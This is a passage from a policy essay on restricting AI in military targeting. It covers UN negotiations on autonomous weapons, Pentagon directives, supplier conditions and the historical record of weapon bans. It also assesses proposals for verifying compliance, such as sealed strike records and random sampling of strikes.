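It also assumes the proposals arrive evenly. If the army spread its 32 reviewers over 24 hours, about eleven would be on duty at once, and they could check 44 targets an hour. If 200 proposals arrived together during an attack, the last would wait about four and a half hours. More staff would shorten the queue, but each target would still take 15 minutes to check, so a mortar crew that fires and leaves within ten minutes would always be gone before the review ended.

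An exception for fleeting targets is therefore hard to avoid, but it can be narrow. The rule could allow a quicker decision when someone is attacking or about to attack, and keep the full review for everyone else, such as a man asleep at home. The man on the track at dusk is a harder case because he might be carrying a mortar to its next firing point, and the brigade would certainly claim that he was.

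### Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks

This rule has the weakest connection to dignity. It fits Heller's view that a human decision about the kind of target is enough, because the limits keep the attack close to what the commander intended. The commander allowed the munition four square kilometres and two hours. A tighter rule might have allowed it one field, ten minutes and one strike. Fewer farmers would have been at risk, and less could have changed between the launch and the strike. But if the man had walked into that field, the munition would still have killed him without anyone considering him.

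Armed forces object least to this rule. A weapon can keep to a time limit without a link to its operator, so the rule works even when communications are jammed. The limits suit missile defences badly, because a ship's gun may need to stand ready for weeks and fire at a dozen missiles in a minute. But negotiators could set looser limits for weapons that only shoot at missiles. Commanders would also want to keep the limits secret, because an enemy who knew them could wait until the weapon's time ran out.

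Limits on area and duration would hardly affect the ranking program, which searches a week of phone records from a whole province. A limit on numbers could work, such as a cap on how many targets one officer may approve in a day. If each target takes 15 minutes to review, the cap would be 32 for an eight-hour day. This would help enforce the duty to judge each strike.

A treaty could combine these rules. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the Secretary-General wants to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and to regulate all others.

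### How the UN drafts changed

The GGE's work mostly resembles the limits on targets, area, duration and numbers. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS listed five measures, in Box III, paragraph 7, that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

- **A:** a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations;
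- **B:** effects that users can adequately anticipate and control, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements;
- **C:** no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself, including through real-time machine learning, unless a human intervenes;
- **D:** a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
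- **E:** a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The brigade's munition could meet the first four measures. The commander made the legal assessment before launching it, it stayed within its area and two-hour limit, it could not change what it targeted, and it could switch itself off at seven o'clock. Only measure E ruled it out, because that measure allows only objects as targets and the munition's target was a man.

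By July 2026 the restriction in measure E had been removed. The ICRC asked states to restore it in a stricter form that would limit the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that an army uses for a day to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard, but it may be back in use as a school bus by the time the weapon finds it.

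On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's lawyer Bonnie Docherty asked the GGE to keep the chain of command, the limits on scale, the rule that only a human may change the parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. In the same statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she asked that the word "human" apply to both judgement and control. The adopted report apparently does not apply it to both. The chair and several governments have since described the requirement as "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether software could exercise some of the control.

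The chair explained other changes in his revision of 3 September to the delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. He deleted a paragraph telling states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. He also softened the December draft's provision that states ensure commanders and operators understand what the weapon can do. The revision asked only that they be able to understand it, since actual understanding is "difficult to ensure". In its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, the campaign group Article 36 had called a duty on users to understand the system a key missing element.

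This change matters for the dignity argument because even Heller's undemanding standard requires a commander to know what kind of target the weapon will attack. A commander who could have read the manual but did not has hardly decided to attack that kind of target.

The report kept the measures in some form. According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair presented it the following week, he or she listed a requirement of control and human judgement and "relevant measures in this regard". How much these measures require is open to dispute. Türkiye stated before adoption that paragraph 36(d) allows a weapon to act by itself within parameters that a human has authorised, and that the text does not require constant direct human control in every phase. On that reading, the munition may still hunt people in the valley. Morales (2026) concluded in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, a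 report for the Spanish newspaper Público, that the UN had defined the weapons but weakened control over them. That seems right for attacks on people.

None of these measures applies to the ranking program, but some would be easy to extend to it. The December draft also asked states to prevent automation bias and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", and both would help an officer who has to check a list.

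### The Pentagon's directive

Armed forces already follow some limits that no treaty imposes. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive therefore does not require anyone to judge each strike.

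It does set limits on time and place. As the Congressional Research Service (2024) summarises it, an autonomous weapon must operate within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or ask the operator for further input. The weapon must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

These rules concern reliability and obedience, not dignity. A munition that accurately hunted people within its four square kilometres could satisfy them if senior officials approved it. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, whose leaders can rewrite it, and it covers weapons but not software that compiles target lists.

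The January 2023 text was evidently still current in July 2026, when Tan argued for updating its definitions. But the government's priority is speed. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Two political commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The declaration is not legally binding, and nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia. In February 2026 the United States declined to join another declaration at a summit in Spain on military AI, so it may now be less willing to support such texts.

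Unlike the directive and the UN drafts, the declaration covers all military AI, including decision-support systems. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits, make informed judgements and resist automation bias. They should also test the systems and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. In the valley, the training would teach the commander how the ranking program goes wrong, but the declaration would not guarantee the commander more than ten seconds or any evidence beyond the ranking. The declaration mentions ethics, but its measures mostly aim to make systems reliable and the people using them careful.

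The first version also asked states to keep human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions about the use of nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, according to the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is not a treaty, does not define human control, and does not bind Biden's successors.

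The nuclear statement is closer in form to the dignity argument than anything the GGE has adopted, because it reserves a decision for people even if a computer would decide better. The leaders were probably concerned that a single error could kill millions, and neither mentioned the dignity of the victims. But the statement shows that two rival powers can agree that people must make a decision without agreeing on the reason.

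It was also an easy case. A president may never have to make the decision, so reserving it for a human is almost no burden, while an army at war may face a thousand decisions a day. The statement has the same gap as a ban on autonomous weapons, because it covers the decision to launch but not the software used to warn a president of an incoming attack. The first version of the declaration would have covered that software.

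### Suppliers' conditions

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can restrict its use by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), reports that Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on mass surveillance of Americans.

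In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March officials were ordered to remove the company's products within 180 days.

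Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk. The ruling restricts the armed forces' use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering a further appeal.

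Anthropic's condition on weapons rested on reliability. In a statement on the day of the refusal, Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. A supporter of the dignity argument would not make that concession. The condition's wording also did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to suggest targets for a person to approve.

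A supplier's condition binds only its own customers, and a government that dislikes it can buy from someone else. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. It published a clause under which its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause leaves most of the decision about human control to the customer, because the department's directive does not require a human to approve each strike and the department can change it.

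Companies can also change their minds. After Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

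## Have weapon bans held without verification?

A government can withdraw its own directive whenever it wants, and a supplier's conditions end with the contract. A treaty is harder to abandon, but a government that limits its own targeting AI will want a way to verify that its enemies are doing the same, such as inspections or declarations. Supporters of a limit can answer that states have banned many weapons without any such verification, and that most of those bans have held.

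They are right that verification has been rare. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reviews attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity. This table draws mainly on that review, and its ratings of military value are rough. Of the nine bans listed, only the 1993 ban on chemical weapons has inspectors.

| Ban | Ground | Means of checking | Military value | Record |
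|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Needless suffering | None | Low against people | Kept in spirit, though armies fire small exploding rounds at equipment |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Needless suffering | None | Moderate: they stop people better than ordinary bullets | Largely kept in war, though police use them |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Needless suffering | None | Unknown at the time | Collapsed in the First World War |
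| Geneva Protocol on gas and germ weapons, 1925 | Needless suffering | None | Low against troops with masks | Little battlefield use in the Second World War, heavy use in the Iran–Iraq War |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Needless suffering | Complaints to the UN Security Council | Uncertain: germs are hard to control | Mostly kept, but not by the Soviet Union |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Needless suffering | Declarations, inspections, supervised destruction | High against unprotected people, low against prepared troops | 99% of declared stocks gone by 2022, but Syria used gas |
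| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Needless suffering | None | Some, but permitted lasers do much the same | No army has fielded them |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Harm to civilians | Annual reports, no standing inspectorate | High for a defender | More than 55 million mines destroyed, five withdrawals |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Harm to civilians | Reports on stockpiles | High against wide targets such as air bases | No use by parties as of 2022, but use by Russia and other outsiders |

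Countries may still be able to check compliance with a treaty that has no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to monitor each other's missiles, and a 1922 treaty on the size of navies had no verification clause, perhaps because governments could see one another building battleships. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, does have inspections. Where nobody can check, a clean record may only mean that nobody has found the violations. The ban on biological weapons would have seemed to be working in 1975, even though the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program.

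### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for prohibiting a weapon on moral grounds before armies use it. In the early 1990s engineers seemed close to building battlefield lasers that could blind soldiers permanently. In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol forbidding lasers "specifically designed" to do so. Scharre and Lamberth report that many armies could build such a laser but none has fielded one.

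The ban on blinding lasers rests on the belief that blinding someone for life is inhumane. It had little to do with protecting civilians, since a soldier can aim a laser at a single enemy. Scharre and Lamberth find this reasoning strange, because the same soldier may lawfully shoot that enemy dead. Horowitz similarly asks why a machine's bullet should be worse than death by fire. A supporter of the dignity argument can point out that states outlawed blinding lasers because they seemed inhumane, without first proving that blinding a soldier was worse than killing him.

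But armies gave up very little under the ban. They may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, and lasers that damage equipment. A violation would be hard to hide, because doctors in field hospitals would notice dozens of soldiers with burnt retinas. Revulsion, the small military sacrifice and the ease of detecting injuries all favoured compliance, and we cannot tell from this one case which mattered most.

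The wording probably helped as well. Scharre and Lamberth think that an early ban lasts longer if it depends on a weapon's purpose rather than on technical details, which engineers can change. But an inspector cannot see a weapon's purpose, since the same laser might dazzle someone a kilometre away and blind someone much closer.

### Anti-personnel mines

Mines are a harder test, because armies had used them for decades and many still wanted them. The CCW's members first tried to regulate them with a 1980 protocol that required armies to keep mines away from towns or mark the minefields. Many armies ignored these rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a complete ban at a CCW conference in 1995, and they had no chance under the consensus rule. Those states and a coalition of campaign groups went outside the CCW, and 122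 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997.

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty report every year on their stockpiles and on the land they have cleared, but no permanent inspectorate checks the reports. Campaigners do much of the checking. Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counts 94 states that have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles they were due to destroy by 2008 and 2010 respectively. Another 62 parties keep some mines for training and research, which the treaty allows.

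Mine casualties have also fallen by more than 75 per cent from their peak in the late 1990s, according to the ICRC's *United Nations General Assembly First Committee on Disarmament and International Security* (2025). It reports that mines killed or injured an estimated 24,000 people a year in the late 1980s. MAG, a mine-clearing charity, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that 115,000 anti-personnel mines were destroyed in 2025.

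Recently, though, casualties have been rising. Landmine Monitor recorded 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the next survey counted 6,929 in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths that year. The increase is poor evidence that treaty members are cheating, because the counts include home-made mines and unexploded bombs, and half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty.

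The withdrawals are more worrying. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Counting a few new members, 162 states remain bound. *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) notes that Finland and Poland had each destroyed at least a million mines. Both now plan to make new ones, as does Lithuania.

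All five countries cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty. Delval and Rogers (2026) explain in *Legality and Reality*, a paper for an Estonian think tank, that mines can help a defender by slowing an advancing army, steering it towards places artillery already covers, and frightening its soldiers. In 2023 dense Russian minefields, part of a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, helped blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive.

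Ukraine is a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, but Landmine Monitor's latest survey found that it has been using anti-personnel mines. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. A state at war also cannot withdraw until the war ends. Delval and Rogers think Ukraine's position helps explain why the Baltic states, Finland and Poland left while they still lawfully could.

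The five left because they were worried about an enemy outside the treaty that was using mines openly and effectively, not because they had caught another member cheating. Inspectors would not have kept them in. If Russia refused to join a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, its neighbours would have the same worry, however good the verification was.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty either, but for years it partly complied because of the stigma the treaty attached to mines. After joining the war in Afghanistan, it used the banned mines only once, in 2002, and in 2014 it promised not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. Abramson reports that in December 2025 Pete Hegseth reversed this policy with a single memo, which removed the geographic limits and let commanders decide where to use mines that deactivate themselves.

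### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Scharre and Lamberth write that the Soviet Union was already building a new generation of biological weapons when it signed the convention. The huge, secret programme continued into the 1990s.

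Outsiders got one strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

The Soviet Union is not known to have used these weapons in battle, so the older ban on using them may have held while the ban on making them failed. Use tends to leave victims whom doctors can examine, whereas production can take place in laboratories and fermentation plants much like those that make vaccines. The stigma did not stop the work, but it probably affected the Soviet government's behaviour, since the government went to great lengths to hide the programme.

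This case is a warning for anyone who wants to limit targeting AI without verification. A government can develop targeting software in an ordinary office, with the same computers and many of the same programs that businesses use. The software also would not escape and expose the program, as anthrax can.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the main example of a weapon ban with inspectors. Its members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By 2022, according to Scharre and Lamberth, they had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks. Inspectors could check this because shells full of nerve agent can be found, counted and burned.

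Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Yet Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the government was responsible. The Security Council, where Russia has a veto, then failed to renew the investigators' mandate.

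Verification in Syria removed a large stockpile that the government might otherwise have used, and it later established who was responsible for an attack. But inspectors could not be sure of finding what the government had not declared, and they had no power to punish the government. Scharre and Lamberth add that Assad had little reason to fear retaliation and that many of his victims were civilians without gas masks. Inspection therefore does not guarantee that a ban will hold, and the ban on blinding lasers has survived without it.

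### Why armies held back

The two world wars are a useful comparison because a treaty banned gas in both. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 canisters towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that the 1899 declaration covered only gas from projectiles, which fit its wording but plainly not its purpose. Britain and France protested, and within months British troops were using chlorine too.

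In the Second World War the major powers had large stocks of gas and hardly used them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth give two reasons. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than one per cent of the dead, so generals no longer expected it to win battles. They also expected the enemy to retaliate with gas. Before the 1925 protocol took effect, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that it would stop binding them if another state broke it.

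Fear of retaliation also fits the exceptions. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Germany murdered people in gas chambers but did not make significant use of gas against armies that could retaliate with their own. Even an informal threat can work. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that French and British troops were torturing and killing prisoners who carried one.

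The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald put more weight on stigma. Price studied chemical weapons and Tannenwald nuclear ones, and both argue that leaders can come to see a weapon as something a civilised state does not use, and so stop considering its advantages as they would any other weapon's. Tannenwald's best evidence is that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in wars against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam.

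Expanding bullets are also good evidence that stigma can sustain a ban. They stop people more reliably than ordinary bullets and are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander, which is why many police forces prefer them. Yet armies have mostly gone without them for more than a century, which is hard to explain by low military value. Habit and the 1899 declaration seem to have made the bullets unacceptable in war, even to governments that arm their police with them.

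But stigma can fade once a weapon proves valuable. Before the First World War, governments agreed not to bomb undefended cities from the air. By the end of the Second, both sides had burned whole cities, and bombing had killed far more civilians than gas ever did on the battlefield. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth use, both conclude that a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important influence on whether states will restrict it. This would explain why most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive.

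Simple rules have also lasted better than complicated ones. "No gas" is easy to understand, and any use is a violation. Governments tried to regulate submarines rather than ban them, requiring them to warn merchant ships and see to the safety of the crews. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot, so the rules collapsed in both world wars. The CCW's rules on marking minefields also failed, and most states later banned anti-personnel mines outright.

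This record suggests that a ban on machines striking people would hold better than limits on area, duration and the number of attacks, which resemble the rules that failed. It also gives reason to doubt a duty to judge each strike, since officers could shorten the review whenever the fighting became intense. But a ban's definitions can contain exceptions. The cluster munitions treaty exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can "detect and engage a single target object". Australia insisted on wording that let it keep an artillery shell of this type. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which find targets in this way, as autonomous weapons, so in 2008 governments treated autonomy as one reason to permit a weapon.

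Low military value seems to matter most in whether states accept a ban, and fear of retaliation in whether they keep it during a war between equals. Stigma also discourages violations and may occasionally be enough on its own, as with expanding bullets. But stigma and retaliation both depend on someone noticing the violation, and states often resist being observed. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy.

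### Is it better to ban a weapon early?

The ICRC argues that the most successful bans, such as those on exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers, came before armies had developed the weapon or used it in battle. An early ban prevents suffering instead of responding to it, and everyone can comply more easily when nobody has the weapon yet. Scharre and Lamberth add that at that stage no army depends on the weapon and no officers have built careers around it.

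Two examples are not many, and the 1899 declarations fit the ICRC's argument poorly. Governments banned gas shells and bombs dropped from balloons before they knew what either could do, and both bans failed in the First World War. The ban on using gas held better in the Second World War, when every major army had gas and knew its limits. An early ban may therefore be easy to sign but fragile, because governments do not yet know the value of what they are giving up.

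Sceptics object that states give up only weapons they do not want. That would explain why the ban on blinding lasers has lasted and why Russia, China and the United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. It also fits the recent withdrawals from the treaty, since many governments may have thought after the Cold War that they would never need mines again. ICRC officials complain that some states now treat such treaties as rules for peacetime, although governments wrote them for war.

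Taken literally, the objection goes too far. Finland gave up a million mines despite its long border with Russia, and many other states have kept their promises after destroying weapons that their armies could have used. States sometimes give up a useful weapon, especially if they have a substitute and do not expect to need the weapon soon, but they rarely give up one that they think their survival depends on.

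An early ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons may still be possible because armies have so far mostly aimed autonomous weapons, other than mines, at objects. It is too late for an early ban on decision-support systems.

### How targeting AI compares

Armies expect a great deal from AI, especially speed and the ability to keep attacking despite jamming. In expected military value, targeting AI is more like aircraft in 1914 than like blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth warn that belief in AI as a "game-changing" technology may discourage limits even where that belief is exaggerated.

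But a limit need not take away everything AI offers. The laser protocol succeeded partly because it banned one narrow use and left armies with a substitute. A duty to review targets properly would likewise let armies keep the software, while a rule against machines striking people would take more away from them. Supporters should therefore compare what an army could do with and without a given rule, rather than defend or attack "military AI" as a whole.

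States have banned weapons already in wide use, such as mines, so the existing use of Maven and Lavender does not make a limit impossible. But the campaign against mines had thousands of civilian victims whose injuries everyone could see and understand. Someone who loses a relative in an air strike usually cannot know whether a program proposed the target, and a government that has built its operations around such programs has little reason to tell them.

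A party to the Mine Ban Treaty can blow up a million mines while others watch. Deleting a million copies of a program would not prove that the program was gone, because the army might have kept one. A bomb that finds its own target may also look exactly like one that does not. Counting objects will not solve these problems, and whether technical tools could is a separate question.

Limits on AI in targeting are also hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge to use "no AI" with a pledge in the late nineteenth century to use "no industrialization", which would have left governments arguing about whether troops could travel by train. States did ban particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. Similarly, negotiators could define an anti-personnel autonomous weapon reasonably well, but they would find it much harder to distinguish a program that ranks suspects from one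 that searches phone records. Many governments would also have to agree, because so many countries can build either program.

Some banned weapons cause characteristic wounds, which help doctors, journalists and enemy soldiers establish that someone has broken a ban. Chlorine burns the lungs, for example, and a mine often takes off a foot. But a post-mortem on someone killed by a guided munition could not show whether the munition chose the target, an operator let a countdown run out without stopping the strike, or a commander approved the target after an hour's thought, because the blast injuries would be the same.

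An army that suspects its enemy of approving targets blindly may therefore stop properly reviewing its own targets, and neither side would be able to prove who stopped first. Outsiders would also have little evidence with which to stigmatize the practice. The public learned how Israeli officers reportedly used Lavender because six of them spoke to a journalist, and the army still disputes what they said.

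## Could compliance with a limit on targeting AI be checked?

A victim's injuries do not show who or what chose the target, so anyone checking a limit on targeting AI has to examine the weapons, the army's records or the people who approve the strikes. Researchers have proposed ways to do all three, and some of these methods might catch an army that let its drones find and attack people on their own. It is much harder to find out whether an officer who approved a name on a list gave it any thought.

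### The same drone, with or without a pilot

Suppose the brigade's government joins a treaty that bans machines from striking people but allows drones with a human pilot. An inspector visits the base and finds forty drones, each with a camera, a small computer, a radio and an explosive charge. A drone that chooses its own targets can have the same parts, so the inspector can learn very little about compliance by looking at the drones.

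The difference is in the software, which the brigade can change quickly. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann consider weapons that can find, track and rank targets but wait for a person's "go" signal. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. The brigade could also show the inspector one version of the program and install another the next day. Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that no autonomous option exists, and think governments would find the attempt far too intrusive.

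An inspector has even less to look at with a decision-support system. The brigade's ranking program may run on a server in another city, and the strike may come from an ordinary howitzer. A careful review differs from a careless one mostly in how the commander thinks, and the only record of that may be a line in a log.

Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing in autonomous mode, and that other countries would notice large-scale trials. But simulations, and tests of drones that the treaty allows, would help an army hide some of this work.

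### What inspectors might give away

A government could let foreign engineers read its code and watch its targeting staff at work, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why it would probably refuse. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the two sides make no deal even if both would benefit from one.

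In one of their examples, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, although it had.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that compliance can sometimes be checked without exposing military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, helped by a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military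 AI Risks*, describe equipment that distinguished two outwardly identical missiles by the neutrons they gave off. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

Coe and Vaynman also model deals without inspections, in which each side relies on its own spies and satellites. In any given period, the chance that a state which arms in secret gets caught is:

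λ + τ(1 − λ)

Here λ is the chance that the arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. In the model, a newly armed state reveals its strength in order to bargain, so success also counts as getting caught. The deal can hold only if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what the deal saves the two sides, is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. If λ is 20 per cent and τ is 10 per cent, the chance of getting caught is 28 per cent. But an army that secretly let its drones choose their targets could benefit on the battlefield without revealing it. Its chance of getting caught would be closer to 10 per cent, so the deal would have to save the two sides much more.

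*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies to see why some are easier to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit a plant learn little about the rest of the army.

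Vaynman and Volpe place technologies in a "dead zone" if they are widely used and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Only intrusive inspections would work for these technologies, and such inspections reveal too much. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times for this reason. The Soviet Union, for example, wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle because a spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in the dead zone and expect controls on military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". A limit on targeting AI may be even harder to check than their theory suggests, because permitted and forbidden drones are both military and may be the same drone.

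They suggest that governments should try to limit how armies use such technologies instead of which ones they own. The drawback is that other states can respond only after the damage is done. But the approach suits a rule about how an army decides to kill, since an army would break that rule through its decisions, not its equipment.

### Sealed records of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal works in this way. It would check individual attacks after they happen:

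1. When an operator selects a target and orders a strike, the control console saves what was on the screen, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device called a "glass box", whose design everyone can inspect, converts this record into a short code, or hash, and stores it with the time. If anyone later alters the record, it will no longer match the hash.
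3. The army keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the strikes.
4. A second glass box on the weapon logs when it fires, so that inspectors can check that the order came first.
5. If there is enough evidence to suspect that a strike was autonomous, the organisation asks for the record and compares it with the hash.

This does much to solve Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the army reveals details only of strikes under suspicion. It would also work against the brigade's munition, because the brigade would have no matching record to produce if the munition killed the man without an order. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, combined with inspections and national intelligence, would make cheating too risky to be worth its uncertain benefits.

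The proposal has several gaps. The organisation can ask about a strike only after someone suspects it, and the scene may give no reason for suspicion. An exploding munition destroys its glass box, so the army would have to send the data back before impact. Gubrud and Altmann would make states register every remotely operated weapon, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, counts around 40 countries with armed drones, and soldiers can assemble small ones near the front. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that it "is difficult" to prove which person gave a command.

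For the ranked list, a recording of the last minute before a strike would start too late to show that a program had picked the man's name days earlier. The army would also have to save the program's version, the score, the threshold and the evidence the commander opened, for strikes by artillery and crewed aircraft as well as drones. Engineers already know how to protect such a log from tampering. *AI Identity* (2026) describes logs in which each entry refers cryptographically to the one before, so nobody can alter an earlier entry unnoticed, though no single standard is in wide use.

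### Sixty strikes chosen at random

Inspectors could avoid having to wait for a suspicion by checking strikes at random. Suppose that 5 per cent of an army's strikes lacked a proper review, and that inspectors read complete and authentic records of 60 of them. The chance that any one record shows a proper review is 0.95, so the chance that all 60 do is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

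1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95, or about 95 per cent

For a given violation rate, the total number of strikes hardly affects the chance that a sample of 60 records will include a violation, as long as the total is much larger than 60. One inspector could review the sample in a week and a half, even at an hour per record. Finding rarer violations requires a larger sample. If only 1 per cent of strikes lacked a proper review, inspectors checking 60 records would find one about 45 per cent of the time, and they would need about 300 records for a 95 per cent chance.

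But an army that tries to follow the rule and breaks it by mistake in 1 per cent of its strikes would also fail the 60-record test 45 per cent of the time. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. If inspectors acted only on three or more bad records, this army would fail about 2 per cent of the time, but the army that breaks the rule in 5 per cent of its strikes would pass about 42 per cent of the time.

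The more serious problem is that the army keeps the records. If it forged a convincing review for four out of every five bad strikes, only 1 per cent of all records would show a violation, and the chance of finding one in a sample of 60 would drop from 95 to 45 per cent. If it forged a convincing review for every bad strike, the inspectors would find nothing, however many records they read.

Outsiders could at least check whether the records are complete, because strikes are hard to hide. Inspectors could make their own list of strikes from satellite images, hospital records and news reports, and then ask for the record of each one. If only the record of the strike on the track at ten past six were missing, the brigade would need to explain why, though it could deny that the munition was its own.

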